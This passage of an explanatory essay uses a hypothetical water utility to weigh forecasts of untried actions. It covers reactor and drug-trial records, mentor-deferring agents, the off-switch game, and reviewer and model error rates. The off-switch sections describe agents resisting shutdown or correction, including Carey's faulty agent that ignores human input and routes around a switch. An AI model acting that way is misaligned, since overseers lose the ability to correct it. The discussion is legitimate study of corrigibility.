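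Warnings have the same problem. If a typhoon had followed Bravo, Pate's withdrawn report would now be a famous example of ignored advice.

Cases still help show how a forecast fails. After TGN1412, a drug developer knows to ask whether the animal has the same target on the same cells as humans. The water utility could ask a similar question about its laboratory tests, which used clean glassware instead of old iron. The utility needs long-run records to estimate a failure rate.

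### Physical constants and their error bars

Physicists have measured quantities such as the speed of light for centuries, and they publish an error estimate with each result. Later, better measurements show whether those estimates were wide enough. Unlike retraction rates, this record includes errors in results that nobody withdrew.

In 1941 the physicist Raymond Birge recommended a value of 299,776 kilometres per second for the speed of light, with a stated error of 4. The modern value is 299,792.458, so he was off by about four times that error.

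Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff examined the history of such measurements in 1986. They used a "surprise index", the share of true values, as established by later work, that fall outside ranges that should contain them 98% of the time. Well-judged ranges would give an index of 2%. They found that physicists had consistently underestimated their errors, much as people do in psychological experiments. When experts and lay people give 98% ranges for quantities that researchers can check, 20% to 45% of the true values typically fall outside.

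Alexander Shlyakhter proposed a correction in the 1990s. In his model, a physicist reports a standard deviation of $\Delta$ when the real one is $t\Delta$. He treated $t$ as uncertain, with a spread $u$ that an analyst can estimate from past errors in the same field. If $u=0$, the errors follow the usual bell curve. If $u$ is 1 or more, the chance of a large error falls roughly exponentially with its size, far more slowly than under the bell curve.

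The next table shows this calculation for $u=1$, assuming that $t$ is never below 1 and its excess over 1 follows half a bell curve. The real standard deviation is then about 1.8 times the reported one on average.

| Error larger than | Chance under the bell curve | Chance after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 reported standard deviations | 4.6% | 25% |
| 3 | 0.27% | 11% |
| 5 | 0.00006% | 1.8% |

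The correction matters most for the rare, large errors that a safety analysis is supposed to rule out. It multiplies the estimated probability of a five-standard-deviation error by about 30,000. This is consistent with *Not Normal* (2016), which compared 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities from physics, medicine and other fields and found disagreements of that size up to 100,000 times as often as the bell curve implies.

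Shlyakhter's method requires a history of similar forecasts from which to estimate $u$, and the utility has none for new additives. Even with such a history, the method would only widen the range around the additive's concentration at the tap, and the forecast would still omit the metals from the pipe walls. Measuring a constant also does not change it, so this record shows how well experts judge their own errors, but not how well they foresee the effects of an action.

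### Reactor accidents

Nuclear engineers calculate how often a reactor's core will suffer serious damage. They list the events that could start an accident, then multiply the chance of each by the chances that the safety systems fail. In a hypothetical example, if a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and the emergency cooling fails one time in 20, this sequence damages the core once in 20,000 years. The engineers add the frequencies of all such sequences to get the total.

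The first large study of this kind, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. The world's power reactors have now run for about 20,000 reactor-years, so the expected number of core melts at that rate is about one. The actual number depends on how one counts core melts.

| What counts | Number | One per | Chance of at least this many at the calculated rate |
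|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents: Three Mile Island (1979), Chernobyl (1986), Fukushima (2011) | 3 | 6,700 reactor-years | 8% |
| Reactors destroyed or badly damaged in them | 5 | 4,000 reactor-years | 0.4% |
| The same, plus partial melts at Fermi 1 (1966) and Saint-Laurent (1969 and 1980) | 8 | 2,500 reactor-years | 0.001% |

The last column treats every event as independent, which is clearly wrong for Fukushima, where one tsunami disabled the cooling of three reactors. Counting accidents is therefore fairer for this test, though counting reactors is more useful for estimating how much damage to expect.

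People also disagree about which reactors to count. The 1975 study analysed two American plants, and Chernobyl had a very different design. American power reactors have had one core melt of the kind the study meant, at Three Mile Island, in roughly 4,500 reactor-years since the first large plants opened. At the calculated rate, the chance of at least one in that time is about 20%, so the American record alone doesn't refute the study. Defenders of nuclear power add that engineers improved reactors after each accident, so the old rate overstates today's risk. Critics can reply that each accident exposed a flaw in the earlier calculations, and that the next one may do so too.

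If three accidents are counted, the observed rate is about three times the calculated rate of 1 in 20,000. That is a respectable result for a forecast of rare events, but even this rough test took half a century of operation.

### New drugs in human trials

Every new drug that enters human trials comes with a forecast, since its developers have reason to think it will be safe and effective. In 2021 the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an American trade group, and two data companies published success rates for 2011 to 2020, based on 12,728 cases in which a drug either moved to the next stage or failed to.

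| Stage | Share that moved on |
|---|---|
| Phase I, mainly a test of safety in a few people | 52.0% |
| Phase II, a first test of whether the drug works | 28.9% |
| Phase III, a large test against a placebo or existing treatment | 57.8% |
| Application for approval | 90.6% |

Multiplying the four rates gives 7.9%, so about one in 13 drugs that enter human trials reaches the market. The lowest rate is in Phase II, where a drug that looked promising in cells and animals has to help patients for the first time. The optimizer's curse explains part of the failure rate, because developers choose the most promising of many candidates. Developers also drop some drugs for commercial reasons, so not every failure reflects a bad forecast.

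A failed drug is usually just useless, however, and the utility is worried about harm. A better figure for harm comes from the European Medicines Agency, which in 2016 counted two severe incidents in about 3,100 first-in-human trials in the EU since 2005. These were TGN1412 and a French trial in January 2016 in which one volunteer died and others went to hospital. That is about one severe incident per 1,550 trials, but with only two incidents, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 in 400 to 1 in 13,000.

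### The closest record to an untried action

First-in-human trials most resemble the additive case. Each trial is an intervention with a substance that nobody has taken before and has a safety analysis written in advance, and the count includes trials in which nothing went wrong. The measurements of constants involve no intervention, and most of the reactor record comes from running familiar machines for another year.

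Even so, a new drug is a new example of a familiar kind of action. Regulators have decades of experience with first doses and know which animal tests to demand. Researchers also limit the possible harm by starting with a very small dose in a few healthy adults, and since 2006 they have usually treated one person first and waited before treating the next. The rate of 1 in 1,550 reflects all these precautions.

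The utility would give its additive to a whole town at once, including infants and people who are already ill. If it used the drug-trial figure as its own failure rate, it would assume more protection than its plan provides.

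## Agents designed to ask before acting without precedent

If the water utility can't find a usable failure rate for its additive, it could build an agent that leaves first attempts to someone else. Several researchers have worked out what such an agent can guarantee. In their models, the agent can hand a decision to a trusted party called a mentor, who at the utility might be an experienced engineer.

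### A pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that judges each plan by the worst result it could plausibly have. The agent starts with a list of models of the world, gives each one a probability, and updates these by Bayes' rule. It makes each decision in four steps:

1. It ranks the models by probability and keeps them from the top down until they cover more than a share $\beta$ of its belief.
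2. For each plan, it computes the expected reward in every model it has kept. The lowest of these figures is the plan's pessimistic value.
3. It picks the plan with the highest pessimistic value.
4. It either follows this plan or lets the mentor choose the next action.

Suppose the utility's agent has three models, and rewards run from 0 to 1.

| Plan | Pipe walls are inert (94%) | Additive loosens the crust (5%) | Additive feeds a bacterium (1%) |
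|---|---|---|---|
| Dose with the additive | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Flush the mains | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

An agent that maximises average reward would dose, earning 0.85 on average. A pessimistic agent with $\beta$ at 90% would also dose, because the first model alone covers 94% of its belief. With $\beta$ at 95%, the agent has to keep the second model too. The worst case for dosing then falls to 0.1, so the agent flushes the mains instead.

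In the fourth step, the agent also uses models of the mentor, which it updates whenever the mentor makes a choice. It randomly draws one model of the world and one of the mentor, in proportion to their probabilities, and computes what that mentor would earn in that world. If the result exceeds the pessimistic value of the agent's own plan by more than a random margin, the agent defers to the mentor. Suppose it draws the world with inert walls and a mentor who would dose. This mentor would earn 0.9, which is 0.3 more than the pessimistic value of flushing. If the margin is drawn uniformly from 0 to 2, the agent has a 15% chance of deferring in this case. It always defers if every plan has a pessimistic value of zero.

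In this example, the agent lets the mentor choose because the mentor might do something the agent won't risk. The mentor, rather than the agent, can then make any first attempts.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually gets at least as much reward as the mentor, and that its chance of deferring falls to zero. It can also do better than the mentor. In one of their examples, the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and another with a reward of 1/2, and the agent learns to take the better action more than half the time.

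### The precedent theorem

Their safety result concerns any kind of event $E$ that a sufficiently simple program could recognise from the record of the agent's actions and observations. If $E$ has never happened, the probability that the agent never causes it for the first time is at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c\,w}.$$

Here $w$ is the probability that the agent initially gives to the true model of the world. A twin of that model would make the same predictions until $E$ happens and then predict zero reward forever. The constant $c$ is the twin's initial probability divided by $w$, so $cw$ is the twin's initial probability.

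If $w$ is 0.1 and $c$ is 0.01, the twin starts with a probability of 0.001. To keep the chance of failure below 1%, the utility would need to set $\beta$ to 0.99999, so that $1-\beta$ is a hundredth of that probability. With $\beta$ at 95%, the formula gives an upper bound of 50 on the chance of failure, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1.

The proof uses the twin as follows:

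1. Until $E$ happens, the twin and the true model predict the same data, so no evidence can change the ratio $c$ between their probabilities.
2. The true model's probability is unlikely to fall very far. The chance that it ever drops to a hundredth of its initial value is at most 1%. In the example, this means that the twin's probability stays above 0.00001 with a probability of at least 99%.
3. As long as it does, the agent can't cover 99.999% of its belief without keeping the twin.
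4. In the twin, a plan whose next action causes $E$ earns nothing, so its pessimistic value is zero. The agent picks another plan or, if all of them are worth zero, defers to the mentor.

Past data often can't distinguish between two models that disagree about a new action. Cohen and Hutter use this limitation to protect against $E$, since the data can't rule out the twin either. The agent's list of models contains a twin for every event that is simple enough, so nobody has to tell the agent what $E$ is. The utility's engineers could get this protection without having thought of the crust.

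### What the theorem assumes

The agent's list has to include the true model, an assumption called realizability, and it has to include the twin as well. A handful of simulations that all treat pipe walls as inert would contain neither. Cohen and Hutter propose a huge list, such as every model that a computer could in principle run, but no real computer could work through it. Their approximate algorithm checks every possible sequence of actions, observations and rewards up to some horizon. Suppose each step has only two possible actions, two observations and two rewards, rewards lose 1% of their weight per step, and the agent wants its estimates to be accurate to within 0.01. It would have to look 459 steps ahead and check more than $10^{414}$ sequences for a single decision.

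Cohen discusses this problem in a forum post of the same title, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (michaelcohen, 2020). He worries that any workable shortcut might ruin the safety results. One shortcut he imagines is an adversary that searches for a simple model that fits the past but predicts that the agent's plan will turn out badly. The utility could try this now by having a second program search for versions of the pipe model that match ten years of readings but predict that the additive does harm.

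The required $\beta$ also rises quickly with the complexity of the event. Suppose the agent halves a model's initial probability for every extra bit in its description. If the twin needs 20 more bits than the true model, $c$ is about one in a million, and $\beta$ has to be about 0.999999999 to get the same 1% limit. Most disasters would take many more bits to describe. Letting the mentor run the network first can raise $w$ to at most 1 but doesn't change $c$.

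An agent this cautious may not be very useful. Cohen says in his post that he doesn't know how useful the agent would be at a clearly safe level of pessimism, and the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah comments that it may end up always deferring. The proof that deferring dies out doesn't establish how long that will take. Cohen and Hutter also cite a 2003 experiment in which Chris Gaskett found that extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

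Another limitation is that the theorem covers only actions that immediately cause $E$, but metals might take weeks to come off the pipe walls. The utility could define $E$ as "an action that will eventually release metals", which happens the moment the valve opens. But a program that recognises this event has to predict the action's effects, so the event may be too complex for the theorem to cover.

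Finally, the mentor has to be safe, because the theorem does not stop the mentor from causing $E$.

### Asking someone to act, or to review

The theorem covers a mentor who acts, not one who checks the agent's plan. Other researchers have proposed having a mentor watch the agent and intervene when necessary. Cohen and Hutter point out that such a mentor may not recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even one too complicated for the mentor to have stumbled into alone.

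Suppose the agent asks the utility's engineer what to do about the brown water. She flushes the mains, and nobody gets hurt. She doesn't know about the crust, but her ignorance does little damage because she stays with treatments she has used for years. If the agent instead shows her a forty-page plan for the additive and asks whether she sees a problem, she may well say no, because she still doesn't know about the crust and the plan is outside her experience. The plan may also be more misleading than an average one, since the agent chose it for its good forecast.

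However, asking the mentor to act means the town goes without the additive even if it would have worked. A mentor's record of safe decisions is weak evidence that she would catch a mistake in someone else's safety analysis, so an external review needs separate evidence that it would catch such mistakes.

### Asking when the situation is unfamiliar

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) describes an agent that doesn't need the heavy computation of Bayesian agents. In each round, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what she would do. Every action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the agent's overall chance is the product of these chances, so small risks accumulate. An agent with a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe in each round has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 rounds.

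The agent never observes these probabilities, so it can learn only from the mentor's answers. Plaut and his co-authors want the agent to become nearly as safe as the mentor over many rounds, while the share of rounds in which it asks the mentor falls towards zero.

They prove that this is impossible in general. In their construction, the possible situations form a line, divided into many equal sections. Each section has one perfectly safe action and one slightly dangerous one, and knowing which is which in one section gives no information about the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million rounds, the agent asks 1,000 questions, and the dangerous action carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000. The agent asks no questions in at least 90% of the sections, so it has to guess there and is wrong about half the time. It therefore takes about 450,000 dangerous actions, and its chance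 of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000, while the mentor would certainly have avoided it.

Few questions are enough if two conditions hold. One is that the mentor follows a pattern that the agent can learn, from a set of possible patterns that it knows in advance. If she always adds chlorine when a reading falls below some threshold, for example, a few well-placed answers will locate the threshold. The other condition, which the paper calls local generalization, is that similar situations call for similar actions. Let $\mu(x, a)$ be the chance of avoiding catastrophe with action $a$ in situation $x$, and let $m(x)$ be the mentor's choice there. Then for some number $L$ and any other situation $x'$,

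$$|\mu(x, m(x)) - \mu(x, m(x'))| \le L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert.$$

So copying what the mentor did in a slightly different situation costs at most a little safety.

The agent uses a standard learning method to propose an action. It then tests whether the action is familiar by finding the most similar past situation in which the mentor, when asked, chose that action. If that situation is too different from the current one, the agent asks the mentor.

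The agent always asks before taking an action the mentor has never chosen. The utility's agent would ask about the additive even if its simulation put the risk at one in a billion. This is an advantage over rules based on the agent's uncertainty, because an agent with a structural error may still be certain.

But the test can fail if its measure of similarity is poor. Once the mentor has dosed a district with plastic pipes, the agent might treat a district with old iron mains as familiar because its pressure, flow and acidity are nearly the same.

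#### When mistakes are permanent

A sequel, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), adds a task for the agent to do well at and actions that can permanently change its environment. In its example problem, "Heaven or Hell", one action leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever, and the agent can't know which is which without trying them. The paper notes that some earlier theories would count an agent in Hell as a success, because they compare it only with what anyone could achieve from there. The paper's own measure compares the agent with a mentor who starts where the agent started and may have gone to Heaven.

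Under conditions like those of the first paper, the sequel proves that the agent's average shortfall per round goes to zero, and so does the share of rounds in which it asks. But the share falls very slowly if it takes many numbers to describe a situation. With $n$ numbers, the limit on questions over $T$ rounds grows roughly as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. This is what the formula gives for a million rounds, leaving out constant factors:

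| Numbers needed to describe a situation | Questions | Share of rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 3% |
| 2 | 100,000 | 10% |
| 10 | 534,000 | 53% |
| 50 | 873,000 | 87% |

A water network has hundreds of sensors, so an engineer could spend years answering the agent's questions. Plaut and his colleagues acknowledge that these limits are weak and that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It also needs a perfect measure of similarity, and they describe detecting unfamiliar situations as a major open problem. They expect that starting the agent with existing data would greatly reduce the number of questions.

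Vanessa Kosoy had already proved a related result in 2019 for what she calls delegative reinforcement learning, in which the agent can also pass decisions to a mentor. According to Plaut and his colleagues, her agent can approach the best possible performance even if the mentor falls short of it, as long as the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. Kosoy assumes a finite number of situations and hypotheses. If dosing were the best action at the utility, her mentor would sometimes have to dose, so someone would still have to try it without precedent.

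### Why an agent would defer at all

These agents ask because their designers built in a rule for asking. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an agent that simply tries to do what is best for a person would choose to let that person stop it.

Let $U$ be the value to a person of an action the agent is considering. The agent can act straight away, switch itself off, which has value 0, or propose the action and wait. A person who knows $U$ and decides rationally will allow the action only if $U$ isn't negative. Waiting is therefore worth $E[\max(U, 0)]$, which is never less than either alternative.

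Suppose the utility's agent thinks the additive has a 90% chance of being worth 1 to the town and a 10% chance of being worth −5. Acting is worth $0.9 - 0.5 = 0.4$ on average. If an engineer who knows the truth decides instead, the town uses the additive only when it helps, which is worth 0.9 on average.

Real engineers make mistakes. If she makes the wrong decision with probability $e$, whether the additive is good or bad, waiting is worth $0.9 - 1.4e$, so the agent should wait only if $e$ is below 36%. The more confident the agent is, the fewer mistakes it will tolerate:

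| Agent's probability that the additive is harmful | The agent waits only if the engineer's error rate is below |
|---|---|
| 10% | 36% |
| 1% | 4.8% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 0 | 0 |

An agent is sometimes right not to let a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the toddler an off switch. Later papers, including *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), also drop the assumption that the person is perfectly rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the person's rationality is limited, the agent will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person wants.

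The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that this uncertainty won't last. An agent can learn what people want by watching them, and the more it learns, the less it gains by deferring. Once it has taken in all the evidence it can get, it has no reason to let anyone stop it. He calls this the problem of fully updated deference. The loss of deference does no harm if the agent has learned the right values, but if its way of learning was faulty, it will be confident, wrong and resistant to correction.

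Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention that an agent with perfect knowledge of people's wishes could still have a reason to defer, because a person may know a fact that the agent lacks. This applies to the water utility, where everyone agrees that poisoned water is bad but is uncertain what happens at the pipe wall. But the agent has to suspect that it is missing something. If it estimates from its simulation that the risk is one in a billion, it will ignore an engineer who makes more than about five mistakes in a billion decisions.

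#### An error the agent cannot doubt

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that uncertainty about people's wishes doesn't help if the agent's reward function contains a mistake. In his example, a risky action is worth $2 - 52\theta$ to the human and a cautious one is worth 1. Only the human knows $\theta$, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In 10% of cases, a programmer has made a sign error and the agent maximises $2 + 52\theta$ instead. The faulty agent prefers the risky action for either value of $\theta$, so it takes that action whatever the human communicates about $\theta$. The human loses 50 when the agent is faulty and $\theta$ is 1, which happens in 5% of cases. These losses lower the expected value by 2.5, which is enough to make it negative.

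Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty agent expects to gain by ignoring it. If the programmers hard-code the agent to shut down when told to, the human can order the cautious action and then a shutdown, for an expected value of 0.9. The danger returns if the agent can find a way around the switch. Carey also tries rewarding the agent for shutting down. If the reward is large, the agent always shuts down and is useless. If the reward is set to make the agent indifferent, even a tiny benefit from avoiding the switch brings back the bad behaviour.

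He concludes that it is better to rely on one small, verified module than on the whole agent being free of errors. At the utility, the module could be a lock on the dosing valve that opens for an unlisted substance only if a second person turns a key. The engineers would also have to lock every other inlet. The lock doesn't check whether the additive is safe, but it works no matter how confident the agent is.

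### Small trials, refusal and the cost of delay

An agent can also get information without a mentor by trying the action where mistakes are recoverable. Most theories of learning rest on the assumption that all mistakes are recoverable, for example because someone resets the agent after each attempt. A trial on an isolated length of old main nearly meets this assumption, since the engineers can throw the pipe away afterwards. Because the trial tests the pipe wall itself, it can also reveal a problem that neither the agent nor the engineers have thought of. Plaut and his colleagues hope that future work will cover learning from mistakes that are bad but not catastrophic, as when someone gets food poisoning and is more careful afterwards.

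A trial can miss harm that is rare or slow. If 2% of the old mains have a fragile crust, a trial on one randomly chosen length has a 98% chance of missing it. That chance falls to 36% with 50 lengths and about 5% with 150. A three-month trial can't reveal damage that begins after a year, however many lengths the utility tests.

Refraining from an unprecedented action avoids any new harm it might cause. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that if an application has no mentor who is almost always safe, it may be better to avoid the application. But the town's water then stays brown, and if the mains are corroding, doing nothing may also cause harm.

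In the formal models in this section, the mentor answers within the same time step, so asking never causes a delay. In practice, delay can be the largest drawback of asking. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each month of brown water is a loss of 1 unit to the town, a poisoning would be a loss of 10,000 units, and the utility is planning for the next ten years. Asking a reviewer takes a month and catches 30% of harmful additives. A trial takes six months and catches 80%. If either finds a problem, the utility gives up on the additive. The table shows the expected loss for each option.

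| Chance that the additive is harmful | Dose at once | Ask first | Trial first | Never dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 | 1.7 | 6.2 | 120 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 8.0 | 8.1 | 120 |
| 1% | 100 | 71 | 27 | 120 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 705 | 215 | 120 |

Each option is best in one of the rows, though asking is only slightly better than a trial. The best option also depends on how urgent the problem is. If the untreated water were making people ill and each month without treatment added 20 units of loss instead of 1, dosing at once would have the lowest expected loss in the first two rows. In the third, asking first would be slightly better than dosing at once.

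The utility can combine the options, for example by asking a corrosion chemist which pipes to include in the trial and what to measure. But it shouldn't use the agent's own simulation to estimate the chance of harm. If the simulation put that chance at one in a billion, the expected loss from dosing at once would be 0.00001 units, too little for the agent to justify spending even an hour on a question.

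## Whether outside reviewers find what the analyst missed

When the water utility compared dosing at once with asking first, it assumed that a reviewer catches 30% of harmful additives. That number was invented, but several experiments have measured how much people notice when part of an analysis is missing or wrong.

### Missing branches in a fault tree

Engineers use a fault tree to organise the ways a system can fail. The failure is at the top, its main causes branch below, and each branch divides into more specific causes. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested whether readers notice when whole branches are missing. Their tree of reasons a car might fail to start had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems".

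Some readers got the full tree, and others got a version without three of the main branches. They all estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged under each heading. The instructions warned them that the main headings probably didn't cover everything. Anyone who fully noticed the gap would have moved the missing causes' share to "all other problems". Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, give the results:

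| Readers | Branches removed | "Other" on the full tree | "Other" on the pruned tree, if readers fully adjusted | "Other" on the pruned tree, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average. Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people, but the mechanics did a bit better than that suggests. When the same three branches were missing, the students moved 16% of the missing share to "other" and the mechanics moved 41%. Only 29 mechanics took part, so the size of this gap is uncertain, but in a later experiment, reported in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were also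 less biased, though they still didn't adjust completely.

In a second study by the same team, people who saw a pruned tree also gave a lower overall chance that a car would fail to start. So an incomplete list of causes can make the total risk look smaller.

These readers weren't asked to list what was missing, and a reviewer who was might do better. But mechanics know faulty ignitions from experience, and nobody has experience with the additive in an old iron main. A corrosion chemist who receives a file with chapters on toxicity, acidity and taste may check all three carefully and never think about the mineral crust. The utility could reduce this problem by asking her to list possible harms herself before she opens the file.

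### Errors planted in scientific papers

Medical journals have tested their reviewers more directly. In 1998, Fiona Godlee and two colleagues put eight weaknesses into a paper that the *BMJ* was about to publish and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied found an average of two. Nobody found more than five, and 16% found none.

*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) describes a larger trial with 607 of the journal's reviewers. Between 418 and 522 people reviewed each of three papers, which had nine major and five minor errors apiece, according to *Keep calm and carry on*. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33% of the major errors. Some reviewers received training between papers, but it made little difference. Cochrane, an organisation that compiles medical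 evidence, looked at ten studies of reviewer training and concluded that it may improve error detection only slightly.

Reviewers might stop after finding one fatal flaw, so these counts may understate what they can find. But stopping early can't fully explain the low counts, because reviewers who recommended publishing the papers found fewer errors than those who rejected them. Reviewers were best at spotting biased assignment of patients to treatments, a standard fault of method, and particularly weak at spotting errors about the context of the study. This suggests that a reviewer for the utility is more likely to notice a badly designed toxicity test than to ask whether toxicity was the right thing to test.

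Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers of real reports of randomised trials identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies. Journal reviewers are usually unpaid and spend a few hours on a paper, so a paid safety reviewer with several weeks and access to the analysts could well do better.

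Researchers have also tested AI reviewers. In 2024, OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to find faults in computer code. It caught about 85% of deliberately inserted bugs, compared with about 25% for paid human reviewers. But its training had included inserted bugs, and it reported more nonexistent problems than the humans did. Real errors in scientific papers proved harder to find. A 2025 benchmark called SPOT contains 83 papers with 91 errors serious enough to lead to corrections or retractions. The best model in the original test, OpenAI's o3, found 21% of them, and only about 6% of the errors it reported matched a known one.

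AI reviewers have improved since then. In late 2025, another team used GPT-5 to look for mistakes in published AI papers. Human experts confirmed 263 of the 316 reported mistakes they checked, though most were fairly minor. This result doesn't show how many mistakes the model missed.

### From detection rates to risk

Suppose a share $q$ of safety analyses have a serious flaw. Reviewers object to a share $d$ of the flawed analyses and, wrongly, to a share $f$ of the sound ones. If the utility drops every project they object to, then

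$$P(\text{flawed} \mid \text{passed}) = \frac{q(1-d)}{q(1-d) + (1-q)(1-f)}.$$

If 1% of analyses are flawed ($q$) and reviewers catch 30% of the flaws ($d$) without raising false objections, about 0.7% of the analyses that pass are still flawed. Reviewers would have to catch about 90% of the flaws to cut that 1% to 0.1%. The agent put the chance of a flaw in the additive analysis at 6%, and passing a review that catches 30% of flaws would lower it to 4.3%. When nearly all the risk comes from the chance that the argument is wrong, the total risk falls in about the same proportion.

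False objections make a review less useful. If reviewers also object to 20% of sound analyses, then only about one objection in 67 concerns a flawed analysis. A utility that keeps getting false objections may start to ignore all objections, including the valid one.

Adding reviewers helps, but less than it seems, because some flaws are easier to spot than others. If each reviewer independently had a 30% chance of catching any flaw, seven would catch 92% of the flaws. Suppose instead that each reviewer has a 70% chance of catching each flaw in the easiest third and a 10% chance of catching each of the rest, so that the average is still 30%. Seven reviewers would then catch only 68%, and it would take about 18 to catch 90%.

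The statisticians Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee worked out the general rule in 1985, for computer programs instead of reviewers. Let $\theta$ be the chance that a randomly chosen reviewer misses a particular flaw, which is higher for hard flaws than for easy ones. The chance that two reviewers both miss a flaw is

$$E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta).$$

In the example this is $0.49 + 0.08$, or 57%, whereas two reviewers with fully independent errors would both miss only 49% of flaws. The reviewers' errors are correlated, even if the two have never met, because the same flaws are hard for both. If nobody in the field knows that an additive can dissolve the crust, $\theta$ is 1 for that flaw, and every reviewer will miss it, however many there are.

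### Programs and models that fail together

The computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption of independence in 1986. Engineers had proposed making software safer by having several teams write the same program separately and using the majority's output. Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification, to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They then ran all 27 programs on a million test inputs.

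The programs were good. Six never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 inputs. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 126 times, but this happened 1,255 times. Some students had made the same mistake, and in other cases different mistakes caused failures on the same difficult inputs.

By their counts, a majority vote among three of the programs goes wrong on about 37 inputs in a million on average. That is 19 times better than a single program, but if the programs failed independently, it would have been about 650 times better. Supporters of the voting method objected that the experiment used students and didn't follow the strict development procedures they recommend. Better procedures might well reduce the overlap in failures, but the experiment still refutes the assumption that people who work separately make independent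 mistakes.

The same thing happens with physical safety systems. Slovic and colleagues mention the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, where a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because nobody had kept their electrical cables apart.

Language models have correlated errors too. In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models and found that, on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked wrong answers at random on a question with four options, they would have agreed a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Shashwat Goel and colleagues found the same trend that year, and also that a model used as a judge gives higher marks to models whose mistakes resemble its own.

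These studies used multiple-choice questions and models that newer ones have replaced, so the exact figures may not apply to a long safety analysis. But even if a utility's agent and its reviewer run on different leading language models, the utility shouldn't multiply their error rates as if they were independent. Better models make fewer mistakes, but different models may share the mistakes that remain.

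### Checking one's own work

An agent could also review its own analysis, which takes little time or money, but early results were poor. In 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues had GPT-4 solve school-level maths problems, then review and revise its answers. Its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5%. Revision did help when the researchers told a model which of its answers were wrong. Kaya Stechly, Karthik Valmeekam and Subbarao Kambhampati got a similar result with puzzles and planning problems in 2024. GPT-4 did worse after criticising its own solutions, but much better with feedback from a program that could reliably check them.

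Newer models are trained to check their reasoning as they go, so these figures are weak evidence of what they can do. A 2025 study by Ken Tsui helps explain the older failures. The 14 open models he tested had the knowledge to find mistakes in their own text but often didn't use it. He placed the same error either in the model's own earlier text or in the user's message. On average, the models failed to correct 64.5% of the errors in their own text that they could correct in the user's. When he added the word "Wait" after the error, this gap shrank by about 89%.

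A fresh copy of the same model can help catch slips such as a decay rate in the wrong units. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported a related problem in November 2025 with a model for mathematical proofs. When the model wrote and graded a proof in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even if a separate verifier could easily find the flaws. To address this, DeepSeek used the verifier to help train the proof writer.

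A fresh copy would not help much with the crust, because it would have learned the same things about pipe walls.

### Safety cases

The law requires some industries to produce a written safety analysis. In Britain this is called a safety case, and in it an operator argues, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. A safety case can fail badly even when it has an outside reviewer. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently prepared a safety case for the aircraft, with another company, QinetiQ, as independent adviser.

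The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found in the Nimrod Review (2009) that BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards in its analysis of the aircraft open and about 30% unclassified when it handed over its work. QinetiQ, the external reviewer, had supported the result without checking it properly. Many of the people involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for over 30 years.

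Leveson, who had run the experiment with the 27 programs, argued in 2011 that the task makes this kind of failure more likely. People asked to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will tend to overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't. She would prefer that analysts try to show that the system is unsafe.

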